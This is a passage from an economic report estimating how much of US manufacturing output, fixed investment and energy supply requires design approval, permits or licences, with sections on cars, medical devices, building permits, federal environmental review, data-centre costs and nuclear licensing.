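Official statistics break down the number of devices by route to market, but not the industry's output. The Government Accountability Office found that about two-thirds of the devices manufacturers listed with the FDA from 2003 to 2007 were exempt, a little under a third had come through clearance, and about 1 percent had gone through full approval. Shares by value must be very different, because one implanted defibrillator costs as much as many thousands of bandages.

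If full approval covers a quarter of the industry's value, clearance half and exemption the rest, approved devices account for 0.10 percent of GDP and cleared devices for 0.21 percent. This split is an assumption, as arbitrary as Crandall's decision to treat half of telecommunications as free. At the extremes, approval and clearance together would cover 0.13 percent of GDP if each category's share of value matched its share of devices, and 0.41 percent if no device were exempt.

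### Cars and other vehicles

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and they attach a label to each car saying so. The agency tests some models after they go on sale and can order a recall.

Under the Clean Air Act, a manufacturer may not sell a new car until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a certificate of conformity with emission standards for the car's "test group", a set of vehicles with similar engines and emission controls. The EPA relies largely on the manufacturer's own tests, which it can repeat in its laboratory. Each certificate covers one model year, so even an unchanged car needs a new one every year, though the manufacturer can often reuse the old test results. The EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, but manufacturers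 still need certificates because limits on other pollutants remain.

In the United States, manufacturers can declare for themselves that a car meets the safety standards, but this option is open mainly to cars that resemble existing ones. The manufacturer of a vehicle that cannot meet the standards, for example because it has no steering wheel or brake pedal, must get an exemption from NHTSA before selling it. An exemption ordinarily allows no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. In June 2025, NHTSA announced a faster procedure for exemption requests.

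The case for counting ordinary cars as approved products depends on how much weight one gives the emissions certificate. Counting the whole car is legally correct, because nobody may sell a new one without the certificate. But the certificate covers only pollution, and a manufacturer can redesign the body, brakes or seats without prior approval.

Motor vehicles, bodies, trailers and parts had a value added of $185.9 billion in 2024, or 0.63 percent of GDP. Vehicle assembly makes up about half of this in the Federal Reserve's breakdown, so counting assembly without parts would give 0.31 percent. Petrol engines and their parts make up 6 percent of the total, so counting only them would give 0.04 percent. Including all parts is more consistent with the aircraft estimate, which also includes parts.

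The same problem arises with tractors, excavators and portable generators, whose engines also need EPA certificates. Farm and construction machinery each make up about 0.1 percent of GDP, so counting the complete machines would add another 0.2 percentage points. Engine manufacturing outside the car and aircraft industries had $11.8 billion of value added in 2024, or 5 percent of the machinery industry's total, according to the Federal Reserve's *Source and Description Tables* (2026). Counting only the engines would add less than 0.04 percentage points.

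### Radio and electrical equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires certification for most products that transmit by radio, including phones and Wi-Fi routers. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a private certification body that the FCC recognises reviews the results and issues the certificate. Devices that emit radio waves only as a side effect, such as servers, usually need just a declaration from the supplier. A robot or appliance maker can often buy a certified radio module and build it in without certifying the radio again.

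In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories and certification bodies that foreign adversaries own or control. The decision left fewer laboratories to choose from, especially in China, but did not change which products need certification.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) generally requires electrical equipment used at work to be tested and listed by a nationally recognised testing laboratory, such as UL or Intertek. If no recognised laboratory certifies that kind of equipment, another public authority can inspect it, and for custom-made equipment the manufacturer's own test data can be enough. Because the duty falls on the employer, a manufacturer may legally sell an unlisted motor controller even if an American factory may not use it.

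Both systems require approval from someone other than the maker, and the law requires the FCC's certificate before sale. Unlike type certification, they let the maker choose among competing laboratories and switch if one is slow. Third-party certification should therefore have a separate total.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts the value added of electrical equipment, appliances and components at $80.2 billion in 2024, or 0.27 percent of GDP. Communications equipment and computers each made up another 0.1 percent in 2023. Many computers carry a safety listing, even though their makers declare the radio emissions themselves. The sum, almost 0.5 percent, is probably too high an estimate for the approved goods in these industries, because it includes wire and components that go into other products, and household appliances that no workplace buys. But it leaves out the electrical controls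 of machines classed in other industries.

### Drones

The approval a drone needs depends on its weight and use. Under the FAA's standard rules, a business can fly a drone that weighs less than 55 pounds without an airworthiness certificate. The pilot needs a licence, and the drone must normally broadcast its identity and position. If the drone has this function built in, the manufacturer files a declaration with the FAA. Some flights over people require a further declaration. Operators have generally needed a type certificate or an exemption to fly heavier drones or to deliver parcels beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to accept manufacturers' declarations for many drones of up to 1,320 pounds that fly beyond the pilot's sight.

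The radio certificate became the greater obstacle for foreign drone manufacturers. On December 22, 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment it considers an unacceptable security risk. New products on the list cannot get a certificate unless the government makes an exception, but shops can keep selling models that already have one. New and existing models both count toward the covered share, but the ban affects only the new ones, which are the exposed part.

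Neither BEA nor the Federal Reserve reports drones separately. Any drones made in American aircraft factories are already in the aerospace figures, so listing them separately would count them twice.

### Robots, machine tools and chips

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and does not approve them before use. Employers must guard dangerous machinery and keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The main American standard for industrial robots, ANSI/A3 R15.06, was updated in 2025 but is voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it. OSHA's electrical rule can still require a listing, or test data from the maker, for the robot's electrical equipment.

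Humanoid robots fall under the same general rules. Unlike an arm bolted to the floor, a walking robot may fall on someone when its power is cut. ISO 25785-1, an international standard for robots that have to keep their balance, was still in draft in 2025. The lack of a finished standard can make buyers and insurers hesitate, but a factory does not need a federal safety agency's consent to use a humanoid robot.

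In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on January 20, 2027. Manufacturers will still declare for themselves that most machines comply, but a short list of products will need outside assessment. The list includes vehicle lifts, certain cartridge-powered tools, and safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It also includes machines with such systems built in, though only the learning system needs the outside assessment. A robot that uses machine learning to detect people and stop in time could therefore need outside assessment, while one that uses it only to sort parcels would not. It is unclear whether the wording covers a neural network that learns during development but no longer changes after sale.

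Most other industrial machinery sold in the United States needs no design approval. By the Federal Reserve's measure, the whole machinery industry's value added was $236.4 billion in 2024. Machine tools accounted for $6.4 billion and chip-making machinery for $7.5 billion. The largest group was "other general purpose machinery", which includes pumps, compressors and conveyors, at $70.9 billion. Machinery was 0.7 percent of GDP in 2023, according to BEA.

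Semiconductors and other electronic components contributed a further 0.4 percent. Chip designers do not need an authority's approval for a new processor. Some chips need a licence for export to certain countries, but not for domestic sale. Electric motors can also be sold without design approval, though a motor for a workplace may need a listing.

An industry's value added can be a poor measure of how much its products are used. In 2024, American factories making servers with x86 processors, the type most common in data centres, had a value added of $3.7 billion, or about 0.01 percent of GDP. This was nearly three times the $1.3 billion of 2021, but it excludes most of the servers installed in the United States, because they are imported.

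### The total and the effect of cars

The estimates for the separate families can now be added up.

| Products | Main control in the US | Working estimate (% of GDP) | Range (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft, engines and parts | Design approval | 0.25 | 0.13–0.28 |
| Medical devices, full approval | Design approval | 0.10 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Medical devices, clearance | Design approval | 0.21 | 0.13–0.27 |
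| **Narrow count** | | **0.56** | **0.26–0.69** |
| Motor vehicles and parts | Emissions certificate; safety self-declared | 0.63 | 0.04–0.63 |
| **Narrow count with cars** | | **1.19** | **0.30–1.32** |
| *Shown apart: electrical, communications and computer equipment* | Largely third-party certification | up to 0.5 | not estimated |

The shares are given to two decimal places so that the sums add up, but they are not that accurate. They come from 2023 and 2024, and the device figures depend heavily on the assumed split. Reactors are left out because they belong under energy supply. Smaller products that need design approval are also left out, including respirators and electrical equipment for underground coal mines. Many commercial ships need Coast Guard approval, but value added in all civilian shipbuilding and repair was only $3.1 billion in 2024, about 0.01 percent of GDP.

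How cars are counted affects the total more than any other single choice. The working estimate of 0.56 percent of GDP rises to 0.60 percent when only engines are counted, 0.87 percent when assembly is counted without parts, and 1.19 percent when the whole vehicle industry is counted. These estimates use the same industry output and differ only in how much of a car the EPA is taken to approve when it certifies the emissions.

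Even the largest total is small compared with manufacturing as a whole. The narrow count is about a tenth of durable-goods output, or about a fifth if it includes cars. Machinery and electronic components together are 1.1 percent of GDP, roughly twice the narrow count without cars, and most of them go on sale without design approval. American GDP was $30.77 trillion in 2025, according to DBnomics' *Gross Domestic Product by Major Type of Product* (2026), so a share of 0.56 percent would be worth about $170 billion a year.

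### Harmonised products in the European Union

European figures appear far larger. BusinessEurope's *Priorities for the free movement of goods 2024-2029* (2024) repeats a 2007 European Commission finding that EU-wide legislation covered 80 percent of industrial production and about 74 percent of trade in manufactures between member states. *Strengthening market surveillance of harmonised industrial products* (Šajn, 2018), a briefing for the European Parliament, put harmonised products at 69 percent of the value of industrial products in the internal market. The 80 percent figure refers to production and the 69 percent figure to products on the market, so the difference isn't evidence of deregulation.

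"Harmonised" means that the same rules apply in every member state, not that an authority approves the product. Under the EU's New Legislative Framework (NLF), the law sets essential requirements, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. The *Position paper on revision of the NLF* from Orgalim, a federation of European technology industries, explains that the standards remain voluntary. If a manufacturer follows a recognised standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but the manufacturer still has to assess the product's risks and is responsible for the result.

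The law for each type of product prescribes one or more assessment procedures, known as modules. Module A is self-declaration by the manufacturer. Other modules require a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, to examine the design or the factory. In its comments on a revision of the framework, VDMA, the association of German machine makers, defended Module A as one of the foundations of the system's success. It also proposed that companies that repeatedly violate safety rules lose access to Module A and have to use notified bodies.

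The percentages combine products that an outside body must approve with products that manufacturers declare compliant themselves. Applying European law to American output is one way to judge the difference. Aircraft also need a type certificate in the EU. All but the lowest-risk medical devices generally need certification by a notified body, so the covered part of that industry is probably similar. For cars, a national authority must approve the whole vehicle type, including brakes, lights, crash protection and emissions. Cars would therefore clearly count, and the total would be about 1.2 percent of GDP, or 12 percent of American manufacturing.

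This comparison is rough because it leaves out several European products that often need a notified body, such as lifts and pressure vessels. Europe's larger car industry would also raise the percentage there. But these factors are too small to explain the difference between 12 percent and the 69 or 80 percent under harmonised rules. The harmonised figures measure how much of industry has to meet common European rules, and most of that industry can sell a new product without prior approval.

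Europe is stricter than the United States for some products and less strict for others. The maker of an electric motor or a control panel for an ordinary European factory can sell it after declaring that it complies, while an American employer generally has to use equipment listed by a testing laboratory. A manufacturer of Wi-Fi routers can declare compliance in the EU if it applies the relevant harmonised standards in full, but it needs a certificate in the United States. In August 2025 the EU added cybersecurity requirements for many internet-connected radio products, and a maker that cannot rely fully on the standards for those requirements has to go to a notified body.

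Self-declaration also has a drawback. Šajn reports that a significant part of harmonised products did not comply with the rules, which led the Commission in 2017 to propose stronger checks on goods already on the market. Such checks can remove dangerous products without delaying the launch of safe ones, but some customers will already have bought the dangerous products by then.

### How much of aircraft output comes from old designs

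The narrow count measures the covered share. For aircraft, deliveries by model give a rough estimate of how much of that share is also exposed. Boeing delivered 348 airliners in 2024, all of types that had received their first FAA type certificate at least 13 years earlier. Of these, 265 were 737s (first certified in 1967), 51 were 787s (2011), 18 were 767s (1982) and 14 were 777s (1995).

The 737 made up 76 percent of the deliveries. Nearly all of these 737s were versions of the 737 MAX, which the FAA first approved in 2017 as a change to the existing type. In 2024, the design was therefore about seven years old counting from its last major approval, or 57 counting from its original certificate.

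Some business jets are more recent designs, such as Gulfstream's G700, which received its certificate in March 2024. If Gulfstream had delivered 50 of them that year at $80 million each, a generous assumption, they would have been worth $4 billion, or 8 percent of the $48.9 billion gross value of American civil aircraft. Even allowing for other new models, about nine-tenths of sales probably came from designs that the FAA had approved before the year began. Newly approved designs would then account for about 0.02 or 0.03 percent of GDP, out of a covered share of 0.25 percent.

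Production can grow quickly without new designs. Boeing delivered 600 airliners in 2025, 72 percent more than in 2024, and all of them were 737s, 767s, 777s and 787s, as in 2024. Part of the increase was a recovery from a strike that had stopped most of its airliner production in the autumn of 2024.

After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA stopped Boeing from raising 737 production above 38 a month. It allowed an increase to 42 in October 2025. An old type certificate therefore does not guarantee that a manufacturer can expand, because the FAA can limit output when it doubts the quality of the factory's work.

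Many medical devices change more often than airliners do, and a device maker generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Cars need new approvals most often, because every model needs a new emissions certificate each year. The whole American car industry therefore formally depends on annual approval, but a manufacturer can usually expect to get the certificate routinely if the engine hasn't changed.

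## Buildings, equipment and the share of investment that needs a permit

Factory-made products that need design approval account for about half a percent of American GDP. Project permits cover a far larger share because almost every new building needs one, and most of what they cover is investment.

American companies and households put about $5.45 trillion into fixed investment in 2025, according to DBnomics' copy of the official accounts, *Table 1.5.5. Gross Domestic Product, Expanded Detail*. That was 17.7 percent of GDP.

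| Type of investment | 2025 (billions) | Share of fixed investment | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $1,200 | 22% | 3.9% |
| Other structures | $890 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Equipment | $1,640 | 30% | 5.3% |
| Software, research and other intellectual property | $1,710 | 31% | 5.6% |
| Total | $5,450 | 100% | 17.7% |

The equipment figure comes from FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment*, a BEA series republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The housing and structures rows are the percentages in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* multiplied by a GDP of $30.77 trillion, and the intellectual property row is the remainder. The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

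BEA revised its accounts in September 2026, but the proportions have changed little. Investment in structures other than housing was about $946 billion in the four quarters to September 2026, according to FRED's quarterly figures, which is still 16 percent of fixed investment.

Recent growth in fixed investment has come mostly from categories other than structures. Fixed investment reached an annual rate of $6.14 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 10 percent more than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Fixed Private Investment*. Spending on non-residential structures rose by 2 percent and accounted for about 4 percent of the increase. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports from the first official estimate that, in the same quarter, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software at 9.6 percent, while housing shrank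 at a rate of 3.3 percent.

After inflation, investment in non-residential structures fell by 5.0 percent in 2025 and investment in housing fell by 2.2 percent, while investment in equipment grew by 8.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). The same table shows investment in non-residential structures growing by 16.7 percent in 2023, when builders needed much the same permits. Interest rates and the federal subsidies that led to a surge in factory building are therefore likelier causes of such large swings than permit requirements.

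### Where builders need a permit

The Census Bureau's Building Permits Survey covers about 20,000 cities, towns and counties that issue permits. Only 1 or 2 percent of new private homes are built outside these places. The survey counts housing but not offices or factories, though the same local departments usually handle permits for those too.

The gaps in building permit requirements are mostly in rural areas. Texas counties, for example, have little power to regulate ordinary construction outside city limits, so a warehouse there may need a septic permit and a fire inspection but no general building permit. Many states also exempt barns and other farm buildings from their building codes.

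Federal buildings are a different kind of exception. The law requires the General Services Administration, which builds many civilian federal offices, to follow national model codes as far as feasible and to let local officials review the plans, but a city can't stop its projects by withholding a permit. The table above excludes these buildings because it covers only private investment. Public construction of all kinds adds roughly $500 billion a year.

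The model building code also exempts utilities from needing a building permit for the equipment they own to generate, transmit and distribute power, but much of that equipment needs approval from other authorities.

Factories ship about 100,000 manufactured homes a year, built on a permanent chassis and delivered by road. The approval process for these homes is closer to that for aircraft. A private agency acting for the Department of Housing and Urban Development approves the design, and the factory can then produce many copies. The local authority permits only the installation and site work, though its zoning rules may still keep such homes out. Reviewing every building separately is therefore a legal choice rather than an inherent requirement of construction.

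### The covered share of investment

To turn the four categories into a covered share, each one needs an estimate of the fraction that passes through approval.

It is reasonable to assume that 80 percent of housing investment needs a permit. The rest includes many small improvements and estate agents' commissions, which the national accounts count as housing investment. For other structures, including factories, shops, power plants and oil wells, this report assumes 95 percent, to allow for farm buildings and places that don't require permits. The accounts count lifts, heating and plumbing as part of the structure, so those need no separate entry.

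Most equipment needs neither a project permit nor design approval. Computers, machine tools, conveyors and robots can be installed in an existing building without a permit, unless the installation involves regulated electrical or mechanical work. The main exceptions are aircraft and medical devices, whose share of equipment investment is assumed to be a tenth in the table. Software and research need no hardware approval.

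| Type of investment | Needs a project permit | Needs design approval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 80% | 0% |
| Other structures | 95% | 0% |
| Equipment | 0% | 10% |
| Software, research and other intellectual property | 0% | 0% |
| **Share of all fixed investment** | **33%** | **3%** |

The narrow count is about 3 percent of fixed investment, and the wide count is about 36 percent. The wide count changes only moderately with the assumed fractions. It falls to 32 percent if the fractions are 70 percent for housing, 90 percent for other structures and 5 percent for equipment. It rises to 44 percent if they are 85 percent for housing, 100 percent for other structures and 30 percent for equipment. The 30 percent for equipment would include business cars and trucks, if an emissions certificate is treated as approval of the whole vehicle.

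Leaving out intellectual property changes the share more. Investment in structures and equipment came to about $3.7 trillion in 2025, and a little over half of that needed some form of prior approval. That total is arguably the better denominator for a question about hardware, though software is a large part of what companies now invest in.

Each project permit covers only one project, so nearly all the investment under these permits is also exposed. The exposed share of investment is therefore close to a third, even if every new building copies an existing one.

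### Routine permits and discretionary decisions

Requiring permits for a third of investment would be a minor obstacle if every permit took a week and no authority could refuse one. Some permits come fairly close to this. When the zoning rules already allow a building, the official must issue the permit once the drawings comply with the code. Planners call such a project "by-right" and the decision "ministerial".

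In a discretionary decision, the authority judges whether a project should go ahead at all. A rezoning, a special exception or a permit to fill a wetland can involve public hearings and negotiated conditions, and the authority can refuse a design that meets every technical standard. Many projects need a discretionary approval and then a routine building permit.

The approval a building needs can change even when its design does not. Until March 2025, developers could build data centres by right in parts of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. The county then began to require a special exception, which its elected board grants or refuses after a hearing. The share of investment that needs a permit stayed the same, because those data centres had always needed building permits, but the risk to a new project rose considerably.

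### How long local permits take

There is no good national figure for how long builders wait for a permit. The Census Bureau counts a permit when the local authority issues it, and its survey doesn't record when the builder applied. Studies of particular places use quite different methods.

The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* asked local architects, builders and officials how long it would take to get all the approvals for a simple, standard two-storey warehouse. They estimated about 81 days for the United States, represented by New York and Los Angeles, including inspections and a water connection. The estimate assumes an uncontroversial project by a company that knows the rules. The Bank ended the series in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several other countries.

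Using administrative records, California's housing department found in its 2023 review of San Francisco that housing projects there took an average of 523 days to get planning approval and another 605 days to get building permits, slower than anywhere else in the state. Developers spent some of that time revising drawings or looking for money. San Francisco also treated building permits as discretionary, which most cities don't. The total of just over three years is best read as a bad case.

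*Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues, 2023) compared apartment projects in Los Angeles that could go ahead by right with projects that needed discretionary approval. The by-right projects got their permits 28 percent faster, after adjustment for differences in the projects and their neighbourhoods. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of discretion, because developers had some choice of route and may have sent their more difficult projects through discretionary review. It also omits projects that developers abandoned or never proposed because they expected a refusal.

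Some states have tried to limit the wait for routine permits. Texas gives cities 45 days to decide on a building permit application or explain why they can't, and a 2023 law lets applicants use a qualified outside reviewer if the city misses a deadline. Such laws can shorten the review of whether plans meet the building code, but they do little for a project that needs rezoning.

### Federal environmental review

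Larger projects may also need federal approval. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions before making them. It applies when a project needs a federal permit, federal money or federal land. An ordinary warehouse on private land usually needs none of these. An agency must finish its NEPA review, which is not itself a permit, before it can lawfully issue one.

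Environmental review has three levels. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, and may require little more than a form. An environmental assessment examines whether the effects could be significant. If they could, the agency prepares an environmental impact statement, which compares alternatives, and invites public comment on it.

McKinsey's *Unlocking US federal permitting* reports that about 100,000 federal actions a year undergo NEPA review. Most of the reviews are short. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that about 95 percent of reviews were categorical exclusions and less than 1 percent were environmental impact statements. The average review is therefore a poor guide to the review of a pipeline or a large mine.

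The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* (2026) reports how long federal environmental reviews take for large projects. FAST-41 is a 2015 programme that coordinates federal permits for projects that opt in, typically those costing more than $200 million, and posts their timetables on a public dashboard. The dashboard also tracks some projects outside the programme. The median categorical exclusion took about one month, the median environmental assessment 17 months and the median environmental impact statement 41 months. The median impact statement took 30 months for projects formally in the programme and 53 months for those listed under the Department of Transportation.

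The researchers warn against applying these medians to federal reviews in general, since the projects are unusually large and get extra coordination. Some entries also look odd. The median for a combined nuclear licence is 3 months, while the median for notifying the FAA of a tall structure is almost 107 months. Small numbers of cases, or dates that cover only part of a procedure, probably distort the medians for several of the less common permits.

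Pipelines on the dashboard needed 8.4 federal permits and reviews on average, with about five in progress at once. Some have to wait for others. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers can't settle a wetland permit until it knows the project's final footprint, which depends on the comparison of alternatives in the NEPA review. After that review, the remaining permits overlap less. The GW Regulatory Studies Center concludes that further time savings may come more from these other permits, and from better coordination after NEPA milestones, than from changes to NEPA.

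Lawsuits can add to the wait. About 30 percent of projects with an impact statement face litigation, according to McKinsey. A district court case typically delays the project by one to two years, and cases that go to appeal take 4.2 years on average to resolve. Agencies won 80 percent of the appeals between 2013 and 2022, but they still write longer reviews to protect themselves against future lawsuits. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' decisions about what a review should cover, which may weaken the incentive to write long reviews.

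Environmental reviews were already getting faster. The share of impact statements that took more than two years fell from 71 percent in 2010–2023 to 61 percent in 2023–2024. Congress passed a law in 2023 that set deadlines and page limits, but the second period is too short to tell how much of the fall the law caused.

### More than a trillion dollars in the queue

In 2025 McKinsey estimated that infrastructure projects worth $240 billion to $280 billion enter federal permitting each year. It also estimated that the process takes four to five years on average, weighted by project value, and that projects worth $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion are in it at any time.

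These three figures are linked. In a queue where as much enters each year as leaves, the amount waiting equals the yearly flow multiplied by the average wait:

stock = yearly flow × waiting time

With $260 billion a year and a wait of four and a half years, the stock is $1.17 trillion. The extremes of the published ranges give $0.96 trillion ($240 billion × 4) and $1.4 trillion ($280 billion × 5), somewhat below McKinsey's own range of $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. To match that range, the average waits would have to be about 4.6 and 5.4 years. Rounding could explain the difference, which doesn't matter much in such a rough estimate.

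The average is weighted by dollars, so a $5 billion project counts a hundred times as much as a $50 million one. This weighting is right for estimating how much investment is waiting, but it makes the average wait longer than the typical project's, because large projects take longer. The weighted average is two to three years in manufacturing and eight to nine in mining.

The investment that passes through the federal permit queue each year is fairly small, equal to 4 to 5 percent of private fixed investment in 2025. The share is a little lower if the total includes public construction, as it should, since many of the projects are roads and transit lines. Local permits cover roughly seven times as much investment. If they took three months on average, which is only an assumption, about $450 billion of building would be waiting for them at any time. The federal queue holds more than twice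 that amount because the wait is so much longer.

The $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion is a stock, not a yearly loss. Suppose that $260 billion of projects enter each year and the wait falls by one year. The projects that would have come out next year come out now, so $520 billion comes out in the first year. After that, the yearly amount returns to $260 billion. The economy gains one extra year's worth of projects once, plus the returns from having them earlier.

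McKinsey puts the unrealised returns on everything in the queue at $100 billion to $140 billion a year, which implies a return of about 9 percent on the stock. Cutting the wait by one year would unlock at least $22 billion, close to 9 percent of one year's flow and about 0.07 percent of GDP. The article also gives a far larger estimate of $1.7 trillion to $2.4 trillion in unrealised cumulative GDP, which includes spending by the workers and suppliers whom the projects would have paid. That estimate needs caution because most of the money for an unbuilt project hasn't been spent and can go elsewhere in the meantime, and many of the workers have other jobs.

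Some projects in the queue would not go ahead even if they got their permits tomorrow, because their owners are still looking for customers or finance, as the Tennessee Valley Authority and Dow were when they received their reactor permits. But the queue also leaves out projects that companies redesigned to avoid federal land, or never proposed.

### A small permitted part can hold up an expensive project

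Shares of spending can also understate how much a project depends on permits, because the part that needs one may be cheap but indispensable. AI data centres are an extreme case. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. At the lower price, a 100-megawatt data centre would cost $5 billion. The cost breakdown below is illustrative, but it fits Huang's figures and common estimates for the building and its systems.

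| Part | Cost (millions) | Share | Main local permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and building shell | $250 | 5% | Building permit, sometimes zoning approval |
| Power equipment | $700 | 14% | Electrical permit; often an air permit for backup generators |
| Cooling | $350 | 7% | Mechanical and plumbing permits |
| Chips, servers and networking | $3,700 | 74% | None |

The shell is 5 percent of the cost. Installing the power and cooling systems also needs permits, which brings the share that needs a permit to 26 percent. The other 74 percent needs no project permit, and the company could legally install it tomorrow in any suitable building that already had enough power. But if no such building is available, the whole $5 billion investment depends on building the shell.

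If servers that have already arrived sit idle through a six-month delay, financing them at 10 percent a year costs $185 million. If they also lose their value evenly over five years, they lose another $370 million during the delay. The total of $555 million is more than twice the price of the shell. A company that foresees the delay will order the servers later or send them to another site, and then loses mainly the income it would have earned in those six months.

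Builders can shorten the wait. The model building code allows a local official to permit the foundations before the drawings for the rest of the building are complete. A company can also start with an existing building, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in 2024 when it put its first large cluster of AI chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis. xAI said that this took 122 days. The electricity supply for an existing building may still need separate approvals.

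The servers have a fraction of zero in the covered share because the law requires no permit for them. That figure is far too low as a measure of what a late permit could hold up. Much of the other equipment in the national accounts also needs no permit, but a company that wants a great deal more of it will eventually need a new building to put it in.

### Data-centre spending and its effect on GDP

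The Census Bureau put American spending on data-centre buildings at an annual rate of about $40 billion in mid-2025, or only some 4 or 5 percent of that year's investment in non-residential structures. The figure excludes servers, and spending on buildings and contents together is many times larger. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending that year, mostly for AI and data centres, though the total is worldwide and also covers things such as Amazon's warehouses.

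Estimates of how much the data-centre boom adds to American GDP vary greatly, largely because they answer different questions. In September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without data centres and information-processing technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). He removed these categories of investment from the growth figure, but did not account for some of the money and workers going elsewhere if the boom had not happened.

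Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, compared investment with its earlier trend instead. They found that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percent larger than it would have been if spending on data centres, power construction, computing equipment, software and research had kept growing as it did from 2011 to 2022. These categories include a good deal of spending unrelated to AI.

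Furman's later estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), is lower. It puts the effect of building data centres at about 0.3 percent of GDP so far, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small compared with the spending mainly because most of the money buys imports, which add to investment but not to domestic production.

Because of imports, permits cover a larger share of what a data centre's construction adds to GDP than of what the data centre costs. If the company in the example imported all its servers and bought everything else from American firms, the project would add $1.3 billion to American GDP while it was being built, all of it from the 26 percent of the cost that needs permits. The real gap is smaller, because American firms design many of the chips and some transformers come from abroad.

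## Energy supply that needs a licence or permit

Data centres need building permits, and the plants that supply their electricity often need approvals of their own. The share of energy supply that depends on prior approval varies more with the choice of measure than the shares of output and investment do. Nuclear reactors, the clearest case of licensed energy hardware, generated 18 percent of American electricity in 2025 but made up only about 0.1 percent of the generating capacity that companies added that year.

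### Shares by source

The energy use figures in the table below come from two US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publications, *U.S. energy facts explained* and *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026). The electricity shares also come from the EIA. The capacity columns are based mainly on the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), which reports 53 gigawatts (GW) added in 2025 and 86 GW planned for 2026.

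| Source | Energy used, 2025 | Electricity generated, 2025 | Capacity added, 2025 | Capacity planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 38% | under 1% | about 1% | under 1% |
| Natural gas | 36% | 41% | about 10% | 7% |
| Coal | 9% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Nuclear | 9% | 18% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Renewables | 9% | 24% | about 60% | 64% |
| Batteries | – | – | 28% | 28% |

The first column includes petrol for cars and gas for heating as well as electricity. It also counts all the heat that reactors produce, about two-thirds of which never becomes electricity. According to the EIA, that heat was 8.2 of the 96.3 quadrillion British thermal units of energy that the country used in 2025. Leaving out the waste heat would reduce the nuclear share from 9 percent to about 3 percent. But the EIA also counts coal and gas by their heat, so comparing the lower figure with those fuels would be unfair.

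Capacity is the most power a plant can produce. Nuclear reactors make up 7.6 percent of US capacity (Tillmann, 2026, *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update*) but generate 18 percent of the electricity because they run nearly all the time. Solar panels produce about a quarter of what they would at full output all year, so figures for new solar capacity overstate how much electricity the panels will add.

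Even after adjusting for this, nuclear power would make up less than 1 percent of the additions in 2025. Nuclear capacity grew by 60 megawatts that year, according to North American Clean Energy (2026). Tillmann puts nuclear power at 0.7 percent of new capacity from 2017 to 2025, nearly all of it from two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

The trend continued in 2026. Lewis (2026), in *EIA*, reports that renewables, including small rooftop systems, generated 29 percent of electricity in the first seven months. Nuclear power generated about 17 percent, calculated from the article's figures. The EIA expected renewables and batteries to add 82.7 GW over the following 12 months, and fossil and nuclear capacity together to fall by 1.4 GW.

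Longer-term plans include more reactors. Tillmann counts 495 GW of generating capacity under development, of which 14 GW, or 2.8 percent, is nuclear. If reactors run 90 percent of the time, gas plants 50 percent, wind farms 34 percent and solar farms 24 percent, nuclear power would supply about 8 percent of the electricity from these projects. However, 11.5 of the 14 GW is only proposed, and developers abandon many proposals. They cancelled nearly 76 GW of planned capacity of all kinds in 2025.

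Nuclear power supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity and 5 percent of its energy. In 2024, companies connected about 7 GW of new reactors and about 585 GW of renewables, so nuclear power made up roughly 1 percent of new capacity. Reactors supply nearly a quarter of the European Union's electricity, so the narrow count is higher there than in the United States.

### Reactor licensing since 2025

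In May 2025 the NRC approved the design of a 77-megawatt reactor module from the American company NuScale after a 22-month review, though each plant that uses the module will still need a licence for its own site.

That same month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate new reactors, and within 12 months on applications to keep existing ones running. It also called for caps on the hourly fees the agency charges applicants, so that a late decision would cost the agency money.

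The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no construction permits for commercial power reactors in 2025, but three for advanced reactors in 2026. The third was for Long Mott (NRC, 2026).

| Plant | Size | Construction permit | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Kemmerer, Wyoming | 345 megawatts | March 2026 | about 22 months |
| Tennessee Valley Authority, Clinch River, Tennessee | 300 megawatts | September 2026 | 14 months |
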